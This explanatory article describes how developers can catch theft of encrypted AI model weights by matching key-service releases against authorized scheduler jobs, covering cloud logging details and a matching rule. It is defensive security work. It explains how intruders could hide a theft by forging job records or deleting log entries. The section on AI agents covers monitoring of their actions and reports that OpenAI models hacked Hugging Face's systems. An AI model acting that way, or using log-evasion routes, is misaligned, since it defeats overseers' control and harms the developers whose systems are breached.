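# Matching Weight-Key Releases to Authorized Training and Inference Jobs

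## How encrypted weights are unlocked and why each unlocking is logged

Matching weight-key releases to authorized jobs is a method for detecting the theft of an AI model. It requires the developer to keep the model encrypted, so that a machine can load it only after obtaining a key from a separate system. That system can log each key it releases. The developer also has a record of which machines were scheduled to train the model or use it to answer users, and when. If the system released a key that no planned work accounts for, someone may have used that key to copy the model. This comparison is called reconciliation, the accounting term for checking records against each other, such as a bank statement against receipts.

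### What a thief gains

A large language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model, including the data, computing power and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

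A thief pays none of those costs. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

The loss is also permanent. A company can cancel a stolen password, but a thief can run stolen weights on their own machines, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and copy them again. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

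An alarm cannot undo a theft once the weights have been copied out, but it may interrupt one in progress, because frontier models run to terabytes and take time to move. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours. However, RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in 4 bits and keep decent performance, and that even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises defenders to assume that a model is effectively at least ten times smaller than its real size. At a tenth of a terabyte, the transfer would take about 13 minutes.

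### From stored file to running model

Encrypting the weights means guarding a key instead of terabytes of data. This is usually done with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A *data key* *d* encrypts the weights *W*, and a *weight key* *k*, which stays inside a *key service* (often called a key management system, or KMS), encrypts the data key. Storage then holds the encrypted weights, E(*d*, *W*), and the encrypted or "wrapped" data key, E(*k*, *d*), where E(*key*, *content*) stands for encryption. Someone who copies both still can't read the weights unless they can get the key service to unwrap the data key with *k*.

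Loading a model then goes as follows.

1. The developer has already encrypted the weights with a fresh data key, had the key service wrap that data key, and destroyed the unwrapped copy. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key lie side by side in storage.
2. A host, meaning a server that is about to run the model, fetches both.
3. The host sends the wrapped data key to the key service, together with proof of its identity.
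4. The key service checks its access policy. If the policy allows the request, the service unwraps the data key with *k* and returns *d* over an encrypted connection. This is a *key release*. The weight key itself never leaves the service.
5. The host uses *d* to decrypt the weights in memory and passes them to its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the model's arithmetic.

A 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes, so the key service can process it almost instantly, whereas sending terabytes of weights through the same service would be impractical. The encrypted weights can stay in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker protection than the machines that decrypt them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that reading the weights then depends on holding an authorization in the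 key service's policy instead of knowing the key.

The log is useful because every host must request *d* from the same service to decrypt the stored weights, and that service can record who asked and when. However, the log covers only the release of the key. A host that keeps *d* can decrypt the file again without another request, and an unencrypted copy of the weights in a forgotten backup can be used without a key.

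### The work that needs the key

A developer's computers load weights all day for legitimate training and inference jobs. A *job* is a piece of work that a person or an automatic rule submits to a scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines. A *training job* runs the calculations that change the weights. It needs existing weights when it resumes an earlier run or fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on narrower material. An *inference job* loads finished weights and uses them to produce answers without changing them.

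A popular model runs in many identical copies at once, called *replicas*, and each must load the weights into its own memory. With *autoscaling*, a rule starts and stops replicas as demand rises and falls, so no person decides each time the weights are loaded.

Requests for the same model's key can come from any of the five settings in which RAND says a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public deployment through a programming interface, and deployment on another organization's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference, though they note that confidential access to the weights also matters for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

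An *attestation* is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software a machine is running. As the machine starts up, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the result. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model runs inside an enclave, a sealed environment whose memory even the host's operating system cannot read. The enclave creates a temporary public key, includes it in its attestation, and sends the attestation to the key service along with the wrapped data key. If the fingerprint matches approved software, the key service encrypts the data key with that public key before sending it back, so neither the host nor anyone else who intercepts it can read it.

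Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the white paper, outlines a version the company was working on. A small "loader" program runs on a separate virtual machine and is the only component with access to decrypted weights. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and the signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. Most of the other inference software can change often without endangering the weights. A key server can check the loader's attestation and withhold the key if the check fails. Anthropic described this work as early research and declined to predict what designs would result.

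Attestation verifies what is running, but not whether there was a legitimate reason to start it. An approved loader produces the same fingerprint whether the scheduler or an intruder launched it.

### Who asks for a log

Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the most direct request for logging. They write that wherever the key service sits, it is important to log its use in decrypting the weights, "in order to track down illicit uses." In their example of an attack, an intruder takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses a cloud provider's built-in key service. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, works out which key protects them, and makes a small edit to the access policy to gain the right to decrypt. The intruder never breaks the encryption, and the key service works as its policy specifies. This release differs from a proper one because no job called for it,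 and a log could show that.

The paper considers two other places to run the key service. A developer can build its own and run it on its own machine. According to the paper, this removes the danger of the policy edit but is difficult to engineer and requires securing a connection over an outside network. Alternatively, the key service can run inside the enclave, so the weight key never exists outside it. The paper interprets RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this last option. The advice to log applies to all three options, though the choice affects who could tamper with the log.

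For especially risky models, the paper adds a measure called "controlled availability", which keeps the key service offline except when the inference service needs to decrypt the weights. This comes close to tying releases to planned work, since a request at any other time fails. It would suit a model that loads a few times a week, but a service that autoscales around the clock would need the key service connected almost constantly. For the periods when the key service is connected, the paper's advice on monitoring gives the purpose of the log but no procedure for telling illicit use from proper use.

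RAND ties logging to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Higher levels require more monitoring.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND adds on logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A record of which account accessed the weights, or the storage that holds them, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A record of all sensitive interactions, in a system that allows writing but no editing |
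| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuing manual monitoring and automated anomaly detection |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for the logs, with comprehensive anomaly detection and alerts over them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring measure; everything from the lower levels still applies |

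The step from SL1 to SL2 matters most for key releases. A developer could meet SL1 with only a log of who downloaded the encrypted file, and that file is harmless without the key. At SL2, RAND calls for all keys to be kept in a key management system and counts direct access to the weights, and any code that can access them, as sensitive interactions. It does not single out key releases, but a request that makes the weights readable seems to fit that definition. The ban on editing is meant to stop an intruder with administrator rights from deleting incriminating log entries.

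From SL3 upward, RAND calls for the log to be reviewed by people and by anomaly detection software, which looks for departures from the normal pattern. This is different from checking whether a job explains each entry. RAND's SL3 rule on deliberately copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data center, comes closest to that check. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each instance. The approval fixes the number of copies in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying, so the copies made can be compared with the number approved. But the rule covers only the making of new copies, which is rare, and not the loading of weights by ordinary jobs.

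These levels rest on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI. RAND presents them as guidance and says explicitly that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, so the case for keeping an uneditable record looks solid. They disagreed about details of SL3 and more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

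*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers SL5, the top security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The preliminary draft of March 2026 supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, but adds surprisingly little on logging. It includes nothing from the catalogue's family of controls on audit records. Its only relevant requirement is one sentence saying that organizations should verify attestations continuously and keep a tamper-evident log of doing so. That log would give a trustworthy history of which software the accelerators were running, but organizations would need another source for the list of jobs that justified running it.

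The draft omits audit logs because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. According to the draft, SL5 is expected to include most controls from existing high-security baselines as well. Two of the draft's other requirements apply to keys. It requires two people to approve privileged operations, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys guarding them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five internal clearances. Each organization defines which operations count as privileged. If that included every routine key release, autoscaling could not work as it does now, so a developer would presumably apply the rule only to actions such as changing the key service's policy.

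The other requirement is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, set low enough to make stealing a whole model impractical. Thiergart and colleagues justify it as protection that works "even if attempts go undetected," meaning even if every log and every check on those logs has failed.

Anthropic's post describes the condition for releasing a key but doesn't mention logging releases or comparing them with jobs. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being named does not imply endorsement, and it also doesn't show what any of the three companies records when it releases a key.

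## The two records being compared

Engineers design the key service's log and the scheduler's job list for purposes other than matching, and the two seldom share an identifier. Before matching entries, a developer has to know what each list contains and which fields an intruder could influence.

### What an AWS log entry contains

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a key service called AWS KMS. Another AWS service, CloudTrail, logs the requests that KMS receives. The request that unwraps a data key has the name Decrypt, so in AWS a key release is a successful Decrypt request. AWS's *Decrypt*, a documentation page, gives sample entries. These are the fields that matter most for matching:

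| Field | Contents in AWS's sample | Use in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time in UTC, to the second | Places the release near a job's start |
| Identity | A user named Alice, with her account number and the identifier of her credential | Links the release to a person, role or job |
| Source address | The network address that sent the request | May identify the host |
| Key | The full identifier of the weight key | Narrows the release to certain models |
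| Encryption context | Two labels, a department and a project | Can identify the exact model |
| Request identifier | A unique code for the request | Can link the entry to a line in the job record |

The AWS log entry omits both the wrapped data key in the request and the unwrapped data key in the response. AWS has to leave out the unwrapped key because anyone who read the log could otherwise decrypt the weights. Omitting the wrapped key is a nuisance because, if one weight key protects the data keys of five models, the releases for all five can look the same.

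The encryption context is a set of labels that the developer attaches when wrapping a data key, and KMS won't unwrap the key unless the requester supplies the same labels. A label with the model's name is therefore reliable, because a thief can't obtain model A's key while claiming to want model B's. But the developer sets the labels before the job exists, so they can't include the job's name unless the developer wraps the data key again for every job.

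The request identifier can also link the two records. KMS logs it and returns it to the requester, so the program that loads the weights could copy it into the job record. Each release would then match a specific job record. This is reliable only if the program has not been compromised, since an intruder who controls the host can also copy the identifier of an improper request into the job record.

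According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, when a host sends a signed attestation to prove what software it is running, the log entry for that request has an extra "recipient" field with information from the attestation. The field's exact contents depend on the attestation method. A software fingerprint doesn't identify the job, though, since thousands of hosts may run the same loader.

Failed requests carry an error code and don't count as releases, but they are still worth watching. AWS logs a cross-account request in both accounts, but if KMS denies it, only the caller's account gets an entry. An outsider who tries and fails to use the developer's key from a separate AWS account may therefore leave nothing in the developer's log.

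### Google Cloud and Azure leave the log off by default

AWS logs all KMS requests unless a customer opts out. Its two main competitors, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, log key releases only if a customer opts in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes a Decrypt request as "data access". Because data access logs can become very large, they are off by default for every service except one database product, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. On Azure, a customer has to switch on logging for each key vault, the store that holds the keys, or set a policy that does so.

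Google Cloud and Azure both log administrative changes automatically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which an intruder edits a key's access policy and then decrypts the weights. On Google Cloud's default settings, the log would show the edit but not the decryption, so the developer would know that somebody had gained the right to use the key but not whether anybody had used it. Azure's defaults would probably have the same effect, since Microsoft's *Audit Key Vault Data Access* also distinguishes management operations from use of the vault's contents.

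| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs key releases by default | Yes | No | No |
| Clue to the host | Source address, or "AWS Internal" | Caller address, "private" or "gce-internal-ip" | Caller address |
| Label from the requester | Encryption context, which must match the one set at wrapping | A field for context from the caller | An optional correlation identifier |
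| Where the entries go | A 90-day history that customers can't edit, and a longer-lived log if the customer creates one | By default, log storage in the customer's project | A storage account that the customer provides |

Microsoft describes Azure's correlation identifier as an optional code that the client can pass to match its own logs with the vault's. A developer could set it to the job's identifier, which would help find the job that a key release supposedly belongs to. Other fields have to confirm the match, because the requester chooses the value and a thief who has seen a real job's identifier can send it. Azure log entries can also arrive up to ten minutes late.

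### When the log does not identify the host

In the previous section's loading procedure, the host itself requests the data key. Many cloud customers use a simpler arrangement, server-side encryption, in which the storage service (S3 on AWS) handles the keys. When a job requests a file, S3 sends the Decrypt request to KMS on the job's behalf, and KMS returns the data key to S3. S3 then decrypts the file and sends the readable contents to the job, so the host never holds the data key.

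AWS gives a sample entry for such a request. It concerns a log file, but a file of weights would produce the same kind of entry. The identity field still shows the role that asked for the file, and the encryption context shows which file. The source address, however, reads only "AWS Internal". If a thief copied the role's credentials to a laptop and used them to download the weights, and the storage policy allowed downloads from outside, the key log would look the same as when a real job loads the model.

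S3 can fill the gap with its own log, which includes the requester's network address for each file, but customers have to turn it on. A developer who relies on server-side encryption therefore needs three records: the key log, the job records, and the storage log that links them.

Google Cloud also omits the address in some cases. It records "private" instead when one Google service calls another over the internal network. For a virtual machine with no external address, it records the internal address if the machine belongs to the same project or organization as the key, and "gce-internal-ip" otherwise. This last case could affect a developer whose computing partner runs the machines, since they may belong to a different organization from the key.

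Even a real address may be ambiguous. Companies often route traffic from a private network through a gateway, which makes every host behind it appear under one address. Private addresses avoid that problem, but a cloud network reuses them as machines come and go, so an address identifies a host only at a given time. Somebody has to record which machine held which address and when.

Shared roles make the identity field ambiguous in the same way. A *role* is a set of permissions that many machines or programs can take on, each receiving a temporary credential. If an inference fleet uses one role called "model-server", the role's name shows only that the key request came from some member of the fleet or from someone holding a stolen copy of a member's credential. When an AWS virtual machine uses the role attached to it, the identity ends by default with the machine's own identifier, but several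 jobs may still share that machine.

### One release can cover many loads

The log doesn't show how often hosts loaded the weights, because a host can keep the data key and reuse it, which is called *caching*. S3 is a notable example of caching.

AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes two ways S3 can use KMS. Normally, each file has its own data key, and S3 calls KMS every time someone requests a file. With the "bucket key" option, S3 keeps a short-lived key for the whole bucket and uses it for many files, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. S3 fetches this key at least once per requester so that each requester appears in the log, but callers with the same role, account and scoping policy count as one requester.

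If 100 hosts load a model made up of 200 files, the log gains at least 20,000 entries without the option, but could gain only one with it if all the hosts share a role. That entry shows the storage area, not the file, so it may not identify the model.

A thief who uses the fleet's role shortly after a real job has loaded the model might therefore create no new entry. S3 also does not check the key's access policy on those later reads, so removing the role from that policy would not stop them until the cached key expired. AWS offers the option for workloads that read millions or billions of files, far more than a model needs. Turning it off for the weights seems well worth the extra cost.

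Caching on the hosts has the same effect, and a developer may want it for speed. A loader that keeps the data key can restart a crashed program without contacting the key service. In a large cluster, one host may decrypt the weights and pass them to a hundred others over the internal network, which is faster than having every host read from storage. The key log then shows one release for a hundred loads, and it would show the same if one more host had loaded the weights.

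The developer has to establish whether hosts cache the data key before writing any matching rule. If every host requests the key for every load and erases it afterwards, each load leaves at least one log entry, so the number of releases is an upper limit on the number of loads. If hosts cache the key, the log covers only the first time each host obtained it, and the developer needs another way to track later loads.

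### What the scheduler stores

Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler, runs programs in small units called *pods*. For each pod it stores a name, a unique identifier, a creation time, the host, the owner, and the *service account*, which is the identity under which the pod's programs act. Following the owner fields upward from a replica usually leads to a *deployment*, the object in which an engineer specified what to serve and how many copies to keep running.

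This record shows the cluster's current state more than its history. When somebody deletes a pod, its entry disappears, and a standard installation keeps the related event messages for about an hour. Kubernetes can write an audit log of who created, changed or deleted each object, but the log is off by default until an administrator supplies a policy for it. A developer who wants to explain last week's key releases needs to have copied the records elsewhere as they appeared.

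Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and training clusters, is better suited to reviewing past jobs. When its accounting database is on, it records each job's number, the user who submitted it, the hosts it ran on, when it was submitted, started and ended, and how it ended. Slurm identifies users by their cluster accounts, which a cloud key service doesn't recognize, so a developer has to match those accounts to the identities the key service uses.

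Neither scheduler has a standard field for the weights that a job will load. The model's name usually appears in a file path or a command that the submitter typed, and nothing stops the program from loading other models. A developer with an in-house scheduler can add the field, along with the approver's name. The field is trustworthy only if something outside the job enforces it, such as a separate weight key for each model and a policy that lets the job use only one key.

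### Getting the job's name into the key log

The two records would be much easier to match if the key log included the job's name. *Workload identity* makes this possible by giving each running program its own credential, instead of a password that an engineer stored on the machine.

SPIFFE is an open standard that gives a program a structured name inside a short-lived certificate or token. Software on the host issues this credential only after checking what the program is, for instance by using the operating system and Kubernetes to find which pod it belongs to. The name can include the job, but many installations identify the program only by its service account. If the developer runs its own key service, that service can accept the SPIFFE credential directly and write the name into its log.

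A pod needs an AWS identity to use AWS KMS, so it has to exchange its credential for a role's temporary credential. Kubernetes signs a token naming the pod's service account, and AWS checks the signature and issues the role's credential if the role trusts that account. The caller can name the session during the exchange, and that name appears in later log entries, so a developer could use a job number as the name. In an AWS sample for a different service, the identity ends in "assumed-role/users/bob", where "bob" is the session name.

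The program often chooses its own session name, so an intruder inside one pod could use another job's number. AWS lets the role's owner restrict which names are accepted, and a trusted intermediary can set the name instead of the program. Without either safeguard, a developer should treat the session name as only a hint and rely more on the role.

All the replicas of one deployment normally share a service account, so a release under that account shows only that some replica of model A requested the key. Matching must then rely on the address, the time and the number of replicas. A separate identity for every pod would remove the guesswork, but it would require issuing and expiring credentials as fast as the fleet starts and stops replicas.

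### Which jobs count as authorized

Even a perfect link between a release and a job is no use if the job itself was improper. A job is *authorized* for a given set of weights if two conditions are true when the key service releases the key:

1. An approved person, or an automatic rule that approved people put in place, caused the job to run.
2. The job has permission to load those particular weights.

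An authorized job is different from one that was *scheduled*, which means that the scheduler accepted it and assigned it to hosts, and from one that *ran*, which means that its programs executed. An intruder with a stolen password can submit an unauthorized job that the scheduler accepts and runs. An approved job may wait in the queue until somebody cancels it, and a key release attributed to that job should be examined closely because the job never ran. Somebody who logs in to a host directly can start a program without going through the scheduler.

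AWS's *Using CloudTrail to identify unexpected behaviors in individual workloads* similarly advises customers to ask whether an unexpected user or role launched a new virtual machine, or whether the launch happened outside the normal pipeline. The scheduler's record can help answer the second question, but it is poor evidence for the first because a scheduler checks only that the submitter has permission to submit, and a stolen credential passes that check. Proof of authorization has to come from elsewhere, such as a configuration file that a second engineer reviewed or a launch request that a manager approved.

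An autoscaled replica is the easy case. The approved rule says which model to serve and sets a minimum and maximum number of copies, say 10 and 200. Copy 37 is authorized because the rule caused it and covers that model. If an intruder raises the maximum to 300, copies 201 to 300 are scheduled and run, but no approved rule covers them. The record therefore has to include the approved version of the rule, since the version in force may have been altered. Google Cloud offers some independent evidence for fleets built on its managed groups of machines, because it logs the machines that autoscaling adds or removes and customers can't switch that log off.

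An automatic restart inherits the original job's authorization if the approval covered restarts. Kubernetes can restart a crashed program inside the same pod, which keeps its name and identifier, or replace the pod with a new one under a new name. Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue under its old number. Inherited authorization should end when the approval does. If a manager cancelled a project on Monday, a restart on Tuesday is not authorized, even if a forgotten setting triggers it. Restarts are frequent on large clusters, so the record has to keep every attempt, not only the latest.

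An engineer's debugging session is harder to classify, because permission to use the weights doesn't make every use of them an authorized job. If the engineer asks the scheduler for an interactive session, the record has a user, a host and a start time, and the session can be approved like any other job. If the engineer instead opens a command line inside a replica that is already serving users, any key request comes from the replica's identity. The log then shows an extra release under a legitimate name, just as it would if someone were stealing the weights from inside that replica. A strict developer would forbid the second method, or at least require the engineer to register the session first. Approval after the fact is risky because a dishonest insider can invent an excuse, so someone else should have to confirm the engineer's explanation.

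### Jobs that AI agents launch

The definition is hardest to apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic published figures about its own agents in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. In a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary put the number at over 30,000.

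These agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 32 million a day. The published figures don't include how many of those decisions launched a job that loads weights. If one in 10,000 did, agents would launch more than 3,000 such jobs a day, too many for people to approve carefully one by one. Most agent jobs would therefore have to qualify under the definition through a rule.

At Anthropic, an automated monitor already checks every agent action before execution, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or roughly 21,000 in total. An action that passes this check isn't necessarily authorized, since a job that loads the wrong model for a plausible experiment may look entirely harmless. The monitor could serve as an approved rule if it also checked that the agent's assignment covers the weights in question, but the reports don't indicate whether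 it does.

A second system reviews what agents have done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human, so a developer can't count on someone noticing an odd job and asking about it.

The assignment may be vague. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a model performs badly on long documents. A human wrote that prompt, but it doesn't specify which weights to load, how many hosts to use or how long to run. To meet the second condition, the developer has to set those limits in advance and attach them to the agent. A job outside the limits is unauthorized even if the agent had good reasons for running it.

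Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* notes that agents can hand hours of work to other agents, so there may be several agents between a researcher and a job. The job record should list the researcher and every agent in that chain, and each agent should have its own workload identity with no more rights than the agent that created it. If agents use the researcher's credential instead, the key log lists the researcher in every entry, and nobody can tell which actions were the researcher's and which were taken by an agent four steps away.

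An agent can also hold valid credentials and still do something nobody wanted. Ghaffary mentions that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer should therefore not put agents on the list of approved people. An agent's request for weights needs approval from a person or under a rule, as a stranger's request would.

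### Why nobody should control both records

The record of key releases and the record of authorized jobs should be kept by different people, just as the person who handles the cash should not also keep the ledger. Otherwise, a thief who controlled both records could falsify one to match the other.

An intruder who obtained the data key on a host that had no authorized reason to load the model could hide this by either deleting the entry from the key log or adding a fake job to the job record. Both records therefore need protection from editing. If the developer applied RAND's requirement of an uneditable log only to the key service, it would not cover the job record.

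An intruder can hide a key theft by adding a fake job to the job record or by deleting the release from the key log. A fake job must match the key log, so the intruder has to enter the real time, identity and address of the theft in the developer's own files and name an approver who can deny having approved it. Deleting the release creates no mismatch, because the job record has no entry for the theft, and only a second copy of the key log would expose the deletion. An intruder who controls both records can make them agree, so a perfect match is no longer evidence that every release was authorized.

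AWS makes log tampering harder in several ways. It keeps a history of the past 90 days that customers can't alter. AWS's *Monitor Amazon KMS keys* mentions a way to check that log files haven't changed since delivery. AWS also logs cross-account requests in both accounts. If the security team keeps the weight key in one account and the computing hosts belong to another, each successful release leaves an entry in both, and different people can administer the two entries.

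There are ways around these protections. A customer can exclude KMS requests from a long-term log, and because the setting covers all of them, a single change leaves the log without the key releases needed for the comparison. AWS can't add the missing entries to that log later. The change creates its own entry, which should set off an alarm, and the separate 90-day history should still contain the releases. On Azure, the log sits in the customer's own storage account, and the customer is responsible for restricting access and deleting old entries. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's account there might erase the evidence with the same rights that allowed the theft.

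Someone with administrator rights over the scheduler can steal the weights without forging anything. They can submit a real job under the correct service account, let it request the key normally, and copy the weights out from inside the job. Both records would be accurate and would match. Only the approval would be missing, so approvals also have to be stored outside the scheduler and controlled by people who can't launch jobs.

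In practice this means at least three systems with separate administrators: the key service and its log, the scheduler, and the system where people approve jobs and rules. The program that compares the records should have read-only access to all three. It is easy to undermine this separation by accident. If all the administrators sign in through one company login system, whoever controls that system can impersonate any of them. An AI agent with maintenance rights over both the scheduler and the log storage creates the same problem.

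## The matching rule, step by step

To compare the two records, a program needs an exact test for whether a key release belongs to a job. Four values from the key log describe a release *r*: the time *t*, the identity *u* that made the request, the host *h* that sent it, and the weight key *k*. An authorized job *j* has six values: an identity *U*, a set of hosts *H*, a start *S*, an end *E*, a permitted key *K*, and an expected number of releases *N*.

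### The condition for a match

A release *r* belongs to a job *j* if it meets four conditions:

1. *u* = *U*: the requester used the job's identity.
2. *h* ∈ *H*: the request came from one of the job's hosts.
3. *k* = *K*: the request was for the key that the job may use.
4. *S* − *c* ≤ *t* ≤ min(*S* + *w*, *E*) + *c*: the release happened inside the matching window.

In the fourth condition, *w* is the width of the window and *c* is a small tolerance for clock differences. The window closes *w* minutes after the job starts or when the job ends, whichever is sooner. Unless *c* covers the gap, a job cancelled at 10:03 therefore can't match a release at 10:06. If one weight key protects several models, the program should also check the model's name in the encryption context.

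A thief on one of the job's hosts could meet all four conditions by requesting the key shortly after the real job did, so *N* limits how many releases the job can explain. A job that starts once on each of 100 hosts, with one release per start, has *N* = 100, and the 101st release needs another explanation.

Checking only the total can miss an extra release. If one host crashes before it requests the key, somebody on another host could request it twice and the total would still be 100. It is safer to divide *N* into *slots*. Each slot permits one release, on one host, after one start, and has its own time window measured from that start.

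Each start needs its own slot because a large training job can restart many times. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a job at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, that used 4,864 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) and went through 26 full startups in 21 hours. At eight GPUs to a host, that is 608 hosts and 15,808 host starts. If every start needed the key and the developer allowed only one release per host for the whole job, 25 of every 26 releases would count as surplus.

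### From log entries to four outcomes

The comparison then runs in five steps.

1. **Collect.** The program fetches the key releases, the scheduler's record of each host start, and the approvals. It also needs evidence of which jobs loaded the weights, such as a "model ready" message.
2. **Wait.** Some entries arrive late, so the program holds back any result that a late entry could change.
3. **Join.** For each release, in order of time, the program looks for an open slot that meets the four conditions.
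4. **Count.** A release that finds an open slot uses it up.
5. **Classify.** The program labels every release, and every load that has no release.

Before the join, the program has to sort the log entries and remove duplicates. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that events appear in the log files in no specific order. Duplicates occur because AWS logs a cross-account release in both accounts. The two entries have different event identifiers but, according to AWS, the same "shared event" identifier, so a program that pools both logs needs to check the shared identifier to avoid counting each cross-account release twice.

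A release may also fit more than one slot. Suppose two jobs with the same identity and key start on the same host, one with a window from 10:00 to 10:10 and the other from 10:04 to 10:14, and releases arrive at 10:05 and 10:12. If the program assigns the first release to the second job, the release at 10:12 fits no remaining slot and sets off a false alarm. The program avoids this by choosing the slot that closes first, which always leaves the fewest releases without a slot.

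| Outcome | Test | Harmless causes | Worrying causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | An open slot meets all four conditions | An ordinary load | A theft from inside the job, or by someone who used a slot the job left open |
| Surplus | The release fits a job, but its slots are used up | A restart that the scheduler didn't record, or a repeated request after a network error | A second copy of the data key for somebody on that host |
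| Unmatched | No slot meets the conditions | A late job entry, a replaced host or a slow start | A stolen credential or an unauthorized job |
| Missing | A job loaded the weights, but no release fits the load | A cached data key, or a late or lost log entry | A deleted log entry, or a readable copy of the weights that needs no key |

A slot may stay open because the job failed before loading the weights, so the program should report a missing release only if other evidence shows that the model loaded.

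How often missing releases occur depends mostly on caching. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that on one production trace, 20 to 46 percent of loads by a system called ServerlessLLM missed the cache in the host's memory. If the cache held decrypted weights, the other 54 to 80 percent of loads would all lack a release, and a missing release would be useless as an alarm. If the cache held only the encrypted file, each load would still need the data key.

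An investigator can check whether the log lost an entry by looking for the second copy in the other account's log. AWS also adds a note to entries that arrived late or that it later corrected, and the note can give an outage as the reason. AWS says outages that prevent a service from logging are exceptionally rare. If dozens of unrelated jobs lack releases at the same time, the log has probably failed, whereas a single case on one host is more likely to involve that host.

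### A worked example

Suppose job A may run on hosts h1, h2 and h3 from 10:00. It has one slot per host start and a ten-minute window. All five releases in this example use A's identity and the key A may use. Job B, which is also approved, loads the weights on h5 at 10:30.

| Time | Host | First result | Result after the late scheduler entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | h1 | Matched | Matched |
| 10:02 | h2 | Matched | Matched |
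| 10:03 | h9 | Unmatched: h9 isn't on A's list | Matched: h9 replaced h3 |
| 10:04 | h1 | Surplus: h1 has used its slot | Surplus |
| No release | h3 | Slot still open | Slot closed |
| 10:30, no release | h5 (job B) | Missing | Missing |
| 11:00 | Unknown | Unmatched: wrong host, and 50 minutes late | Unmatched |

The late entry changes the result for h9 from a possible theft to an ordinary hardware swap, provided that the scheduler made the swap and nobody wrote the entry afterwards to cover a theft. The entry should also close h3's slot, because otherwise someone with access to h3 could request the key before 10:10 and get a match.

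The two releases on h1 show why separate slots are useful. On the first pass, h1 and h2 together account for three releases, which matches A's total, so a program that checked only the total would not detect a problem.

The rule labels the 10:04 release "surplus" only because it came second. A thief may have requested the key at 10:01 and the real job may have requested it at 10:04, so an investigator has to examine both releases. A record of the loading program crashing on h1 at 10:03 would explain why there were two.

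The 11:00 release is the most serious of the five because it fails on both host and time, and a late job entry would have to correct both. Job B's missing release is ambiguous. If h5 had loaded the same model earlier that morning, it may have kept the data key. If h5 had never loaded the model, the investigator should ask where the readable weights came from.

### How wide the window should be

A narrow window produces false alarms when a legitimate host starts slowly, while a wide one gives a thief more time to use a slot that the real job has left open. The right width depends on the delay between a host's start and its key request, which can be much shorter than the time until the model is ready.

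Li and colleagues provide the most useful figures for training, from more than 28,000 jobs on one ByteDance cluster. A job typically waited about 100 seconds for machines, but some waited several hours. A window that opened at submission would have to cover those hours, so the window should open when the scheduler assigns the host. After that, loading the software image took 20 to 40 seconds and setting up the environment took 100 to 300 seconds. In one job on 1,440 machines, launching the programs and building the empty model took about another minute before the weights began to load. If the loading program requested the key at that point, the release would come roughly three to seven minutes after the scheduler assigned the host, and a ten-minute window would cover it.

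In the same job, loading the saved weights took over three minutes, and in a job on 384 machines it took more than ten. If the host downloads the whole file before requesting the key, that time adds to the other delays, and many releases would miss a ten-minute window. A loading program that requests the key first avoids this problem but keeps the data key in memory for longer.

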